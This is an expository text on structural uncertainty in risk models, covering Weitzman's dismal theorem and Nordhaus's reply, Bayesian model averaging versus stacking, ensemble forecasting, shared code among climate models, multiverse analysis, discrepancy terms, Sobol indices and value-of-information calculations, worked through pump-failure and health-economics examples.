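Suppose first that the logarithm of *C* follows a normal distribution with known mean μ and standard deviation *s*. The average of *C*^(−η) is then exp(−ημ + η²*s*²/2). This is finite because, although terrible futures are possible, their probability shrinks faster than *C*^(−η) grows as *C* approaches zero.

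Now suppose that *s* is unknown. The analyst has *n* past observations and a prior (a starting set of credences) proportional to *s*^(−*k*), which makes large values of *s* unlikely but never excludes them. A limited sample fits a moderate *s* best, but it could also have come from a much larger one. Averaging the bell curves over all these possible spreads gives a Student-t distribution, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but has fat tails, meaning that probabilities fall more slowly towards the extremes. The probability of an outcome at least five units below the centre is about one in 3.5 million under a standard bell curve, but one in 3,700 under a Student-t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which corresponds to *n* + *k* of about ten.

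With the Student-t curve, the average value of an extra unit of consumption becomes infinite. Each one-unit drop in the logarithm of consumption cuts consumption by 63% and, with η = 2, multiplies the value of an extra unit by 7.4. Between 20 and 21 units down, the Student-t curve loses only about 40% of its height, so the product of that height and the value of an extra unit grows, and it keeps growing further out. The bell curve would fall to about a billionth of its height over the same step. More data make the Student-t tail thinner, but with any finite amount of data, the value of an extra unit eventually grows faster than the tail shrinks.

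Weitzman shows that this also happens with distributions other than the bell curve when the spread is unknown. The result holds under very general conditions, even for a distribution that would rule out unlimited losses if the spread were known. It requires that losses have no known limit, that marginal utility grow without bound as consumption approaches zero, and that the prior not give too little weight to large spreads.

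Weitzman avoids the absurd result of an infinite willingness to pay by putting a floor under consumption, based on how much a society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction. What he calls the dismal theorem is that willingness to pay grows without limit as the value assigned to survival increases.

In one of his examples, there's a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. If survival is worth 1,000 times current consumption per person, society should be willing to give up 83% of its consumption to remove the risk. That falls to 33% if survival is worth 100 times consumption, and to 5% if it's worth ten times. Nobody knows the right multiple for a civilisation, though studies put it at roughly 100 for a single person's life.

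### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, accepted that the choice of distribution matters, but concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and doesn't apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. He expanded the critique the following year.

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) objected first to the value placed on near-zero consumption. He pointed out that this type of utility function implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a hit is 10^(−1,000,000). Real societies tolerate tiny chances of ruin when prevention is extremely expensive. The theorem also contains no policies. If nothing can stop the worst asteroids, they are irrelevant to the decision, however bad they would be.

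Nordhaus also thought that physics could limit the tail. He used ice-core data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide is unlikely to warm the planet by more than about 12°C, and that this rules out the infinite result. Weitzman had already answered that a limit on temperature doesn't give a useful limit on damage. Economists' usual damage formula leaves a fraction 1/(1 + *aT*²) of consumption after *T* degrees of warming, and Weitzman thought exp(−*aT*²) at least as reasonable. If both are set to give a 2.5% loss at 2.5°C, they nearly agree at 5°C, leaving about 90% of consumption. At 20°C, where there are no data, the first leaves 38% and the second 20%, so the formulas diverge in the same way as the two flood curves.

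Nordhaus then tested the tail against historical data. He collected changes in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and found declines of more than half in 1.1% of the observations. He fitted a power law to the declines and found that, with a typical exponent of 3, the expected value of an extra unit would be infinite only if risk aversion were at least 4, which he considered too high.

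The margin may be smaller than that. Nordhaus's condition uses the exponent of a probability density, but the exponents he estimates seem to describe cumulative probability, which would lower the threshold from 4 to 3. For the worst declines, his estimated exponent is 2.36, not far above Weitzman's risk aversion of 2. The record also consists of slumps in single countries while the rest of the world kept functioning, so it is weak evidence about a global collapse.

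Anthoff and Tol (2022), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, tested the theorem more directly by measuring how fat the tails were in estimates of the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Results from two of their three climate-economy models didn't support the theorem. Results from the third supported it at low discount rates, which give more weight to the distant future, and previously published estimates gave it qualified support.

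### What is left of the result

Nordhaus's criticisms are strong enough that nobody should take the infinity as a finding about climate change. But the estimate can still depend heavily on assumptions that data can't settle. Nordhaus distinguishes "strong tail dominance", where the estimate never converges as the analyst includes ever rarer events, from "weak tail dominance", where it eventually converges but the rare events still matter a lot. He found no convincing case of the strong kind, but warned analysts to watch for it, and listed "robotic enslavement" among the exotic possibilities. Weitzman had named "runaway computer systems" in a similar list, though he considered climate change more worrying.

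The theorem is about expected loss, so it gives no reason to think an AI catastrophe is more likely. The probability of extinction can't exceed 100%, whatever the shape of the tail. The theorem bears on how much people should pay to reduce a given probability of catastrophe, and that amount depends on how bad they think the outcome would be.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, also considers a policymaker who gives even odds to his fat-tailed model and a critic's thin-tailed one. He argues that policy should lean towards the fat-tailed model, because wrongly rejecting it would lead to much larger losses. If the thin-tailed model gives an expected loss of 1 and the fat-tailed one gives 1,000, the average at even odds is about 500. With only 10% credence in the fat-tailed model, the average is still about 100.

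This is sensible when both models have evidence behind them, but it's easy to abuse. Anyone can propose a model with a bigger catastrophe, and that model will dominate the average unless the policymaker gives it a very small weight.

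## Running and averaging rival models

Weitzman's policymaker averaged two models of climate damage using weights chosen by judgement. Statisticians can instead calculate the weights from data when there are plenty, and combined forecasts of weather and epidemics have a good record. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the same formulas mostly return the weights the analyst started with.

### Keeping the results apart

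The simplest way to use several models is to run them all and report the answers side by side, as in the pump table and the groundwater studies. In *A framework for dealing with uncertainty due to model structure error*, Refsgaard, van der Sluijs and colleagues (2006) recommend a careful version of this for environmental models that have to predict beyond their data, a situation they call extrapolation. The analyst builds several conceptual models, assesses how well founded each one is, and then judges whether the set adequately represents the range of plausible models. Most earlier research dealt with interpolation, where field data exist for the quantity of interest and the analyst can therefore test a model's structure directly.

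A side-by-side comparison needs no weights, which helps when nobody has good grounds for choosing them. But some people need a single number, such as an insurer deciding how much capital to hold. If the insurer holds enough for the worst model in the set, the most pessimistic model alone determines the amount. Bignozzi and Tsanakas (2016), in *Model uncertainty in risk capital measurement*, tested several rules for setting capital on simulated losses. Model uncertainty still had a substantial effect under worst-case rules, while Bayesian methods that used several candidate models removed part of the error.

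### Bayesian model averaging

In Bayesian model averaging, the analyst starts by giving each model *M*ₖ a prior weight, p(*M*ₖ), which is a credence in that model before seeing the data. The next step is to calculate how probable the observed data *y* were according to each model. The analyst multiplies this by the prior weight and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p(*M*ₖ | *y*) = p(*y* | *M*ₖ) p(*M*ₖ) / Σⱼ p(*y* | *M*ⱼ) p(*M*ⱼ)

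These are the posterior weights. The prediction for an outcome Δ is the average of the models' predictions using those weights:

p(Δ | *y*) = Σₖ p(Δ | *M*ₖ, *y*) p(*M*ₖ | *y*)

For example, a new type of machine might have a 2% chance of failing within a year under model A and a 30% chance under model B. Ten of the machines then run for a year without a failure. The probability of that is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, if A is right, and 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, if B is right. With equal prior weights, A's posterior weight is 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.028), or 97%, and the averaged chance that another machine fails within a year is 2.9%.

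| Prior weights, A to B | No data | 10 machines, no failures | 20 machines, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 4.8% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 1 to 1 | 16% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| 1 to 9 | 27.2% | 8.6% | 2.3% |

After twenty machines, the weights people started with hardly affect the average. Without data, the average is 2% plus 28 percentage points times the weight on B, so it depends only on the weights they chose.

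If A and B are models of an AI catastrophe, only the "no data" column is available. The years that have passed without a catastrophe don't help much in weighting the models if both put nearly all of the danger in later years, because both gave a quiet start about the same probability. The models might make different predictions about something people can observe sooner, such as how AI systems behave in tests, and those observations could shift the weights. But a model can be right about the early steps and wrong about the last one. For example, the groundwater models gave similar water levels, which people had measured, but different ages for the water.

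Someone who has equal credence in the two models, and none in any other, should have a 16% credence in the catastrophe. But that figure is no better supported than the equal weights, which depend on which models happen to be on the list. Adding a lightly edited copy of B that also gives 30% would raise the equally weighted average to 20.7% without any new evidence about the world.

The weights can also depend on the priors for each model's uncertain parameters, because p(*y* | *M*ₖ) averages the fit over all the parameter values that the model allowed in advance. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, give the example of a parameter whose estimate is likely to be between −1 and 1, with a bell-shaped prior of width 10. Widening the prior to 100 would hardly change the estimate, but it would divide p(*y* | *M*ₖ) by about ten, because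 the model would then spread its probability over many values that fit badly. If two models had equal weights, widening the prior in one of them this way would change the weights to roughly 91% and 9%.

### When none of the models is true

Each model's posterior weight is the probability that it is the true one. The weights add up to 1, so the formula assumes that the true model is on the list, which statisticians call the M-closed setting. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) defines the M-open setting as one where a true model exists but nobody can specify it. Models of reactors, economies or AI development are simplifications, so they belong in the M-open setting.

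Yao and colleagues use a simple simulation to show what goes wrong when none of the candidate models is correct. They drew data from a bell curve centred on 3.4 and offered eight candidates, bell curves of the same width centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. As the data accumulate, Bayesian model averaging puts all its weight on the candidate centred on 3, because it is closest to the true centre.

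This happens quickly. If the observations average 3.4, each one multiplies the odds in favour of 3 over 4 by about 1.1. The odds are 4.5 to 1 after 15 observations and about 485 million to 1 after 200. An analyst who took these odds literally would be almost certain of a false model and would have thrown out one that was only slightly worse. The variance between models would also shrink to almost nothing.

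Having the true model on the list doesn't guarantee a good result either. In another of their simulations, one of 15 candidate models was correct. With large samples, most of the methods they compared found it, but Bayesian model averaging did poorly because of the priors on the parameters.

### Stacking

Stacking chooses weights by how well the combined models predict, without asking which model is true. The analyst leaves out one observation, fits every model to the rest, and records the probability that each model gives to the missing observation. After doing this for each observation in turn, the analyst picks the weights *w*ₖ that maximise the average log score,

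(1/*n*) Σᵢ log Σₖ *w*ₖ p(*y*ᵢ | *y*₋ᵢ, *M*ₖ)

where *y*₋ᵢ means all the data except observation *i*. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.

This rewards models that make up for each other's mistakes. Suppose model A gives a probability of 0.8 to half of the left-out observations and 0.2 to the other half, and model B does the reverse. Each model alone scores the same as a model that gives 0.4 to every observation. An equal mixture of the two gives 0.5 to every observation, so it scores better than either alone.

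In the simulation with eight bell curves, stacking kept a combination of candidates and predicted better than Bayesian model averaging except when there were very few observations. Yao and colleagues then added more and more copies of the candidate centred on 4. Each copy added prior weight, so Bayesian model averaging put more total weight on that candidate and its predictions got worse. The copies did not affect stacking, because they made no new mixtures possible.

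These problems may become more common as software makes it easier to generate models. In a method called Large Language Bayes, a language model writes the candidate models. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) argues that there is no reason to expect the true model to be among them, and therefore recommends stacking.

Stacking was unstable in very small samples, and the shortcut that Yao and colleagues used to avoid refitting every model worked poorly when there were fewer than five observations per parameter. Stacking also finds only the best mixture of the models on the list, which may still be bad. An unprecedented catastrophe has no past outcomes to leave out, so the weights can't be calculated from how well the models predict it. An analyst could stack the models on some other quantity, but would then have to assume that models that predict it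 well also predict the catastrophe well.

### Forecasts that get checked every day or week

Weather forecasters have the data that these methods need. Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005) studied two-day temperature forecasts for the Pacific Northwest from January to June 2000 in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*. Each forecast consisted of five runs. If the real temperature behaved like a sixth run, it would be equally likely to take any of the six places when all six were ranked. Four of those places lie between the lowest and highest forecasts, so that range should have contained the real temperature two thirds of the time, but it did so only 29% of the time.

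Raftery and colleagues first corrected each run for its usual errors. They then drew a bell curve around each corrected forecast and took a weighted average of the curves, estimating the weights and the curves' width from the previous 25 days of data. The resulting 66.7% intervals contained the actual temperature 66.9% of the time, and the 90% intervals contained it 90.0% of the time. For one afternoon in June, the five runs forecast temperatures from 10.8°C to 18.6°C at Packwood, Washington. The actual temperature was 19.5°C, which was above all five forecasts but inside the method's 90% interval.

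This is good evidence that past errors can be used to fix overconfident forecasts, but weak evidence about averaging rival structures. The five runs used the same weather model with different starting data. Much of the improvement came from widening the intervals. The range of the five runs was 2.5 degrees wide on average, and the new 66.7% interval was 5.3 degrees wide. The averaged forecast's average error was only 3% smaller than that of the best single run after correction. Despite its name, the method sets the weights so that the mixture best fits past temperatures, which is closer to stacking than to the formula for posterior weights.

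It also handled near-copies sensibly. Three of the five runs started from data produced by the same organisation, and their forecasts had correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. One of these three was the third most accurate of the five, but it got a weight of only 0.03 in the June forecast because the other two already contained nearly all the information in it. The forecasters dropped it that August.

Epidemic forecasts are a better test of averaging because the models really do differ. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models that forecast weekly COVID-19 deaths in the United States over 79 weeks. Some simulated how the disease spreads, while others mostly extended recent trends. One of the 28 was an ensemble that combined the others' forecasts. Its error was 39% lower than that of a baseline that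 assumed deaths would stay at last week's level. Its 95% intervals contained the actual number of deaths 90% of the time.

The best single model came close, with an error 37% below the baseline's. But nine of the other models did no better than the baseline, and nobody knew in April 2020 which nine they would be. The ensemble was rarely the best forecast for a given week and place, but it was usually among the better ones.

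The ensemble was less reliable when the trend changed. The models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. Averaging doesn't remove an error that most of the models share. In some waves, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the actual number of deaths less than 80% of the time. Across the teams that forecast all 50 states, errors were also about 76% larger four weeks ahead than one week ahead.

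Even with results arriving every week, it's hard to learn which models should get more weight. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza*, tried six ways of weighting forecasts of US hospital admissions by their recent accuracy. In each of three flu seasons, at least one of the six beat the unweighted median, but it wasn't consistently the same one. In national forecasts, a weighted median based on the previous six weeks had 3% less error than the unweighted median in the first season, 9% less in the second and 8% more in the third. One weighted mean had more than three times the error of the unweighted median in the first season. Frutos and colleagues suggest that the unweighted median may be the best choice for now.

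If weekly results from about 30 teams can't settle the weights, any precise set of weights for models of AI catastrophe deserves suspicion.

### Climate models with shared ancestors

When many models agree, counting each one as a separate piece of evidence can be misleading, and climate scientists have studied why. Modelling centres often start from another centre's code, use many of the same published formulas for processes such as cloud formation, and test their models against the same data. A mistake in any of these can appear in models from several countries.

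Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, traced the ancestry of 167 models, focusing on the code for the atmosphere. In the published version, Kuma et al. (2023) sort them into 12 main families. Three families supplied about 70% of the model runs in the sixth round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, which collects results from centres around the world. Their share was 50% in the third round and 52% in the fifth. A family's size depends partly on whether its code is public or widely licensed, which lets other centres build on it, so larger families are not necessarily more accurate.

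Kuma and colleagues cite a study by Pennell and Reichler that looked at how similar the errors of 24 climate models were and concluded that they were worth about 8 independent models. A standard formula shows how little overlap this takes. If every pair of models has errors with correlation ρ, then *n* models reduce the variance of the average error as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 24 models to count as 8, ρ has to be only about 0.09. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth no more than about 12 independent ones. Real climate models are not all equally related, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why adding more models of the same kind soon stops helping.

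One remedy is to give each family or branch a weight and divide it among the members. On average, the models in the sixth round had a climate sensitivity 0.47°C higher than those in the fifth. When Kuma and colleagues weighted the models by ancestry, the gap shrank to 0.06°C, which suggests that much of it came from which families had submitted more runs. But the weighting increased the gap in the heating effect of doubled carbon dioxide by more than half.

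Another remedy is to keep only models that look reasonably independent. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) picks a subset based on the models' structure and shared components. It also allows for an unknown difference between the climate and what the models have in common, because even independent models can all be wrong in the same way.

Both remedies can discard useful information. Models may be similar because they have all become more accurate, and a centre may copy a model because it is good. Kuma and colleagues point out that the models' output alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations from shared code. Checking models against today's climate doesn't settle the question either, because a model can match it well and still be wrong about how it will change.

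The same problem is likely to affect models of AI catastrophe if their builders have read the same arguments and borrow each other's lists of steps. Five such models that all give about 10% could provide little more evidence than one model would.

### Running every combination

All of these methods start with a finished list of models. In a multiverse analysis, the analyst generates the list by identifying the defensible options for each modeling choice and running every combination. A specification-curve analysis sorts the results from lowest to highest and marks which options produced each one. Both methods cover every combination of the listed options, whereas many-analyst studies show the combinations that different teams happen to choose. The number of models doubles with each yes-or-no choice, so ten such choices give 1,024 models.

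The two-pump system makes a small multiverse of twelve combinations. The failure probability per pump can be 0.005, 0.01 or 0.02, the pumps can fail independently or share 10% of their failures, and the plant can need one working pump or both.

| Structure | Lowest result | Middle result | Highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pump is enough, independent | 0.000025 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| One pump is enough, 10% shared | 0.00052 | 0.00108 | 0.00232 |
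| Both pumps needed, 10% shared | 0.0095 | 0.0189 | 0.0376 |
| Both pumps needed, independent | 0.0100 | 0.0199 | 0.0396 |

The highest result is about 1,600 times the lowest. The median is 0.0059, which falls in the gap between the second and third rows, so none of the twelve models gives a result close to it. An analyst who reported only the median would hide the most useful finding, that the plant's operators urgently need to find out whether one pump is enough.

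Running all the combinations also shows how the choices interact. Including shared failures raises the middle result nearly elevenfold if one pump is enough, but lowers it slightly if both are needed, because two failures that happen together stop the system only once. An analyst who started by assuming that both pumps were needed, and then changed one choice at a time, would conclude that shared failures hardly matter.

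The main objection is that someone has to decide which options are defensible. If an analyst considers it too far-fetched that both pumps are needed and leaves that option out, the median falls from 0.0059 to 0.00046, a factor of nearly thirteen, without any new test or data. Bignozzi and Tsanakas likewise say that the choice of candidate models in finance strongly affects the capital estimate and is itself a possible source of error.

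The usual reply is that every analysis involves this judgement. Someone who publishes a single model has also chosen which models to include, often without saying what the alternatives were. A published list of options is easier to criticise, because a reader who disagrees can add or remove an option and rerun the analysis. Bignozzi and Tsanakas take a similar approach, repeating their calculations under a range of plausible models because they can't know the true one.

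The reply is a good reason to publish the whole distribution, but not to treat it as a probability distribution. Four of the twelve pump models put the chance of failure below one in a thousand, but that doesn't mean there is a one-in-three chance that the true figure is that low. Treating the count as a probability gives every combination equal weight, even those that nobody finds likely. Adding a few more values for the share of common failures would also change the fraction. And all twelve models cover only pump failures, so they leave out other ways to lose the system, such as an empty water tank.

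## Searching one model for errors and omissions

An analyst needs a list of alternatives to run every combination, but many analysts have only one model. They can still check that model for steps that could be wrong, estimate how much each mistake would matter, and search for events it leaves out.

### A term for the gap between model and reality

A discrepancy term is an added quantity that stands for the gap between a model's output and reality. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, added one to the model as a whole. If *X* is the inputs, *f* is the model and *Z* is the real quantity, then

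*Z* = *f*(*X*) + δ

Here δ is the error that would remain even if every input had its true value, so it measures only structural error. Kennedy and O'Hagan estimated δ by comparing the model's output with measurements, and tried the method on data from a radiation release at Tomsk.

This is hard even with plenty of measurements. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) uses the example of a machine that turns effort *x* into work *y*. The model is *y* = β*x*, where β is the machine's efficiency. The true efficiency is 0.65, but the real machine loses some work to friction, and the loss grows with effort, so *y* = 0.65*x* / (1 + 0.05*x*).

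O'Hagan first fitted the model without a discrepancy term. With unlimited data, the estimate of β converges to 0.605 for efforts between 0.1 and 2, 0.565 for efforts up to 4, and 0.529 for efforts from 2 to 6. All three are wrong, and more data only make the analyst more confident in the wrong value. With 91 measurements at efforts up to 4, the estimate is 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012, so the true value is more than six standard deviations away.

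A discrepancy term removes this false confidence, but it doesn't recover the true efficiency. At an effort of 4, the machine does about 2.17 units of work. An efficiency of 0.65 with a discrepancy of −0.43 fits this, and so does an efficiency of 0.54 with no discrepancy. Any efficiency can match the data if it is paired with the right discrepancy. Predictions inside the range of the data are still good, because they depend only on the sum of the model's output and the discrepancy. Outside that range, predictions depend heavily on how the sum is split between the two. At an effort of 20, the real machine does 6.5 units of work, while an efficiency of 0.54 with no discrepancy gives 10.8.

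Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied this machine and recovered the true efficiency only when they started with realistic assumptions about the discrepancy. For example, an analyst who understands friction can say in advance that the loss is zero at zero effort and grows with effort. Someone modelling an unprecedented disaster rarely knows that much about how the model is wrong.

### Asking about each step

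Strong, Oakley and Chilcott (2012), in *Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models*, used a model that predicts whether it is worthwhile for British doctors to prescribe exercise. Its output is the net benefit per patient, which is the value of the health gained minus the extra cost. Nobody had measured this output, so there were no data from which to estimate δ, and it is hard to guess the error in a whole model directly.

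They therefore split the model into sub-functions, each of which calculates one quantity from others, and asked whether each would give the right answer if its inputs were exactly right. Some would by definition, such as the one that subtracts costs from benefits. Another sub-function adds the cost of heart disease to the cost of a stroke to get the cost of a patient who has both. Treating the two together may cost more or less than treating them separately, so they gave this sub-function a discrepancy term.

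The next step is elicitation, which means asking people to state their beliefs as probabilities. Strong and colleagues used their own judgement and gave each error a typical size (a standard deviation) of about 5% of the quantity it affected, in either direction. They then varied 48 discrepancy terms and 24 uncertain inputs together in a Monte Carlo simulation. In the results below, a year of healthy life is valued at £20,000.

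| Version of the model | Mean net benefit | 95% interval | Chance that prescribing is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | £247 | −£315 to £1,002 | 77% |
| With discrepancy terms | £247 | −£886 to £1,444 | 66% |
| After rebuilding one step | £71 | −£273 to £572 | 59% |

Strong and colleagues then calculated how much the variance in the net benefit would fall, on average, if they learned the true value of each discrepancy. The important discrepancies were all in the step that calculates how many people end up healthy or with each combination of diseases. The two most important accounted for 27% and 26% of the variance, while each discrepancy outside that step accounted for less than 1%. Learning all the discrepancies would reduce the variance by twice as much as learning all the inputs. The pattern was similar in all 81 combinations they tried of halving or doubling the sizes of different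 groups of discrepancies.

In the original model, a fixed share of the people who took up exercise kept it up. In the revised model, about half of those still exercising dropped out each year, and the mean net benefit was 71% lower.

The discrepancy terms identified the right step but did not show that fixing it would lower the benefit. Each term was as likely to raise the result as to lower it, so the mean stayed at £247. An analyst could use a term that is more likely to move the result in one direction, but as Strong and colleagues point out, this amounts to judging that the original model is wrong. It is then usually better to fix the model.

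The method probably also exaggerated how much this step mattered. Prescribing exercise raises the share of people who take it up from about 25% to 29%, and about half of them keep going, so the benefit depends on two or three extra people per hundred. Strong and colleagues drew the errors independently for patients with and without a prescription. An error that affected both groups equally would mostly cancel out, but the 81 combinations didn't include shared errors.

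Strong's doctoral thesis, *Managing Structural Uncertainty in Health Economic Decision Models* (2012), dealt with this problem in a model of two HIV treatments. One scenario, in which the errors for the two treatments had a correlation of 0.9, needed 126 discrepancy terms. Three yearly risks of death could each be wrong by a different amount at each of 21 points in time under each treatment. Strong described the terms with a few smooth curves instead of choosing 126 sizes separately.

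The same questions can be used to find the step that needs a discrepancy term in the calculation for the two backup pumps. Multiplying the pumps' failure probabilities gives the right answer only if the failures are independent. An analyst who assumed a 5% error in this step would set the term at only 0.000005. If the pumps share 10% of their failures, the real error is nearly 200 times that, so the analyst would understate the risk even after finding the right step.

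*Overcoming structural uncertainty in computer models* (2014), a plain-language account of later work by Strong and Oakley, says these judgements will be crude at best and recommends a generous range. When a model multiplies several small probabilities, that range may have to cover errors of a factor of ten or more.

Experiments on the model can replace some of the guesswork. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) suggests letting a fixed parameter vary over time or space, or adding random noise to the quantities the model carries from one step to the next. The analyst then measures how much the output changes. This method covers only errors that the analyst can imitate by perturbing the existing model.

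### Modelling choices as switches

An analyst who knows the alternative to a step in the model can program both versions, with a switch between them, instead of guessing the size of the error. Health economists usually just report the results of a few alternative scenarios. *A Framework for Addressing Structural Uncertainty in Decision Models* proposes adding parameters that cover all the structural choices, so that uncertainty about them is simulated together with the model's other uncertainties.

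The analyst can then calculate the share of the output's variance that each switch or parameter explains. This share is a Sobol index, also known as a main effect index:

*S*ᵢ = Var(E[*Y* | *X*ᵢ]) / Var(*Y*)

Strong and colleagues used this formula to rank their discrepancy terms. The ranking of uncertainties in earthquake losses in Guadeloupe was also based on indices of this kind.

The pump system is a small example with one switch (whether the pumps share 10% of their failures) and one parameter (each pump's failure probability). The system works if at least one pump works, and the two settings of the switch are equally likely. The results are the number of system failures per 10,000 times the plant needs the pumps.

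| Each pump fails with | Chance of this value | Independent | 10% shared | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 25% | 0.25 | 5.20 | 2.73 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 1.00 | 10.81 | 5.91 |
| 0.02 | 25% | 4.00 | 23.24 | 13.62 |
| Average | | 1.56 | 12.52 | 7.04 |

The index for the switch is the variance between the two models' averages (1.56 and 12.52) divided by the total variance. This is 30.0 out of 52.8, or 57%, the same split as in the first section.

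For the parameter, the analyst takes the variance of the averages in the last column (2.73, 5.91 and 13.62), weighted by their probabilities. This variance is 16.1, so the index is 31%. The remaining 13% or so is an interaction between the two, because shared failures add about 5 system failures per 10,000 if the pumps are good and about 19 if they're bad.

The total effect index, which includes interactions, is 70% for the switch and 43% for the parameter. Strong recommends calculating this index before concluding that an input doesn't matter. If a modelling choice raises the result in half of all cases and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, its main effect is zero, even though it changes the result in every case.

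The index also depends on the credence given to each setting. The switch explains 63% of the variance with a 10% credence in shared failures but only 21% with a 90% credence, because most of the variance then comes from uncertainty about the pumps within the model that includes shared failures.

### What knowing the right structure would be worth

A switch can explain most of the variance and still be irrelevant to a decision. Value-of-information analysis deals with this by estimating how much learning something would reduce the expected loss from a decision, as Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2019) describe in *Value of Information*. If *d* is the option chosen, NB is its net benefit and δ is the unknown structural error, the value of learning δ is

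E[max_d E(NB_d | δ)] − max_d E(NB_d)

The first term is the average result if the decision-maker learns δ before choosing, and the second is the result of choosing without knowing δ.

Suppose a plant will need its two backup pumps once, and losing both would cost £1 billion. Each pump fails with probability 0.01, and there is a 50% chance that the pumps share 10% of their failures. For £300,000, the manager can hire separate maintenance crews, which would remove any shared failures.

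If shared failures exist, they have a probability of 0.001, so the crews save £1 million on average, for a net gain of £700,000. If they don't exist, the plant wastes £300,000. At even odds, the expected gain from hiring the crews is £200,000, so the manager should hire them. But a manager who could first find out whether shared failures exist would hire the crews only if they do, for an expected gain of £350,000. Knowing the right structure is therefore worth the difference, £150,000, and the manager shouldn't pay more than that for an investigation.

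If the crews cost £2 million, they wouldn't be worth hiring under either structure, so the manager would gain nothing by finding out which one was right, however much of the variance the switch explained.

Strong and Oakley (2014) apply this calculation to discrepancy terms in *When is a model good enough?* They loosely interpret the value of learning all the terms as an upper limit on the value of improving the model. A better model would normally be worth less because it brings new uncertain inputs, as the yearly dropout rate did in the exercise model. If the limit is small, the analyst can stop improving the model and make the decision.

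This is the most practical of these methods because it gives the analyst a reason to stop searching. But the limit still depends on guesses about the size of the errors. An analyst who assumed errors of 5% in the pump calculation would conclude that nothing was worth investigating. Even in health economics, where much of this work has been done, *Exploring structural uncertainty in model-based economic evaluations* (2015) found that researchers had given little thought to which forms of structural sensitivity analysis best support decisions.

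### Checking predictions against outcomes

When outcomes are known, an analyst can back-test a model by comparing its predictions with data not used to build or calibrate it. Modellers used to define "validation" this way. The National Academies' *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007) points out that the word leads people to expect the model to pass, while "evaluation" leaves the result open.

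A failed test can show what a model is missing. *An approach for identifying sources of inadequacy and upgrades in models* (2017) describes a model of the temperature inside a test box. After calibrating it, the researchers suspected that the modelled box had too little capacity to store heat. They tried several variants, two of which weren't a significant improvement, and kept the changes that made the measurements much more probable. The final version, with more heat capacity, predicted the temperature in one experiment with a typical error of 0.67°C.

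Another warning sign is a parameter whose best value depends on which data the analyst uses. *Gaussian mixture models for model improvement* (2026) tries fitting different groups of experiments with different sets of parameters, because a deficient model can't reproduce all the measurements with a single set. In O'Hagan's machine example, the estimated efficiency falls from 0.605 at low efforts to 0.529 at higher ones, though efficiency is supposed to be constant. An analyst who had never considered friction could notice the drop and look for a cause.

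A discrepancy term can hide this kind of evidence by making a poor model predict well. *Bayesian Calibration and Model Assessment of Cell Migration Dynamics* (2025) reports a model error of 0.0948 with the most probable parameters and 0.0068 with the discrepancy term included. The term removed 93% of the error, so reporting only the smaller figure would hide how little the model itself explained.

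An analyst modelling an unprecedented disaster may still be able to back-test some earlier steps. Strong and colleagues prefer to split a model so that people can observe each sub-function's inputs and outputs. For example, a plant can count how often both pumps fail in the same test to check the step where the analyst multiplied their failure probabilities.

### Looking for missing events

In Strong's HIV model, patients could stay in the same state of health or get worse, but not get better. Researchers published the original version in 1997, and doctors have since learned that patients can recover. The discrepancy terms changed only the probabilities of moves already in the model, so none of them allowed a recovery. Strong knew this and used the old model only as an illustration. An analyst in 1997 who thought recovery was impossible would have had no reason to add a term for it.

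Strong and colleagues added two terms to the exercise model as a sort of catch-all. One covered health effects outside the three diseases they had modelled, including injuries from exercise, and the other covered the costs of other diseases. They gave both the same 5% as most of the other terms. This is better than leaving those effects out, but they could not use the model to check whether 5% was enough.

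Engineers use checklists to find events they might otherwise forget. The simplest is a list of causes of past accidents. A hazard and operability study is more open-ended. A team goes through a plant's pipes and vessels one section at a time and applies words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to the flow. For each combination, the team asks what could cause it and what would happen next. "Reverse flow" might remind someone that a valve could leak backwards, even if none has at that plant. But the team still has to recognise the cause, which is harder with a new technology that has few accidents to learn from.

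Checklists can also cover the modelling itself. *Accounting for methodological, structural, and parameter uncertainty in decision-analytic models* (Bilcke, Beutels and colleagues, 2011) includes one in a step-by-step guide for health economists. An analyst can use it as a reminder to consider structural uncertainty, but won't learn from a general checklist which event is missing from a particular model.

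An independent review adds people who may notice hazards the first analysts missed. It works best if the reviewers write their own list of hazards before they see the original, because people who start from someone else's list tend to stay close to it. When several teams analysed the same ammonia plant, each team listed some accidents that others had missed.

The overlap between two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards neither team found. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards, there are 30 in total. The two lists contain 25 different hazards, so about five are missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks.

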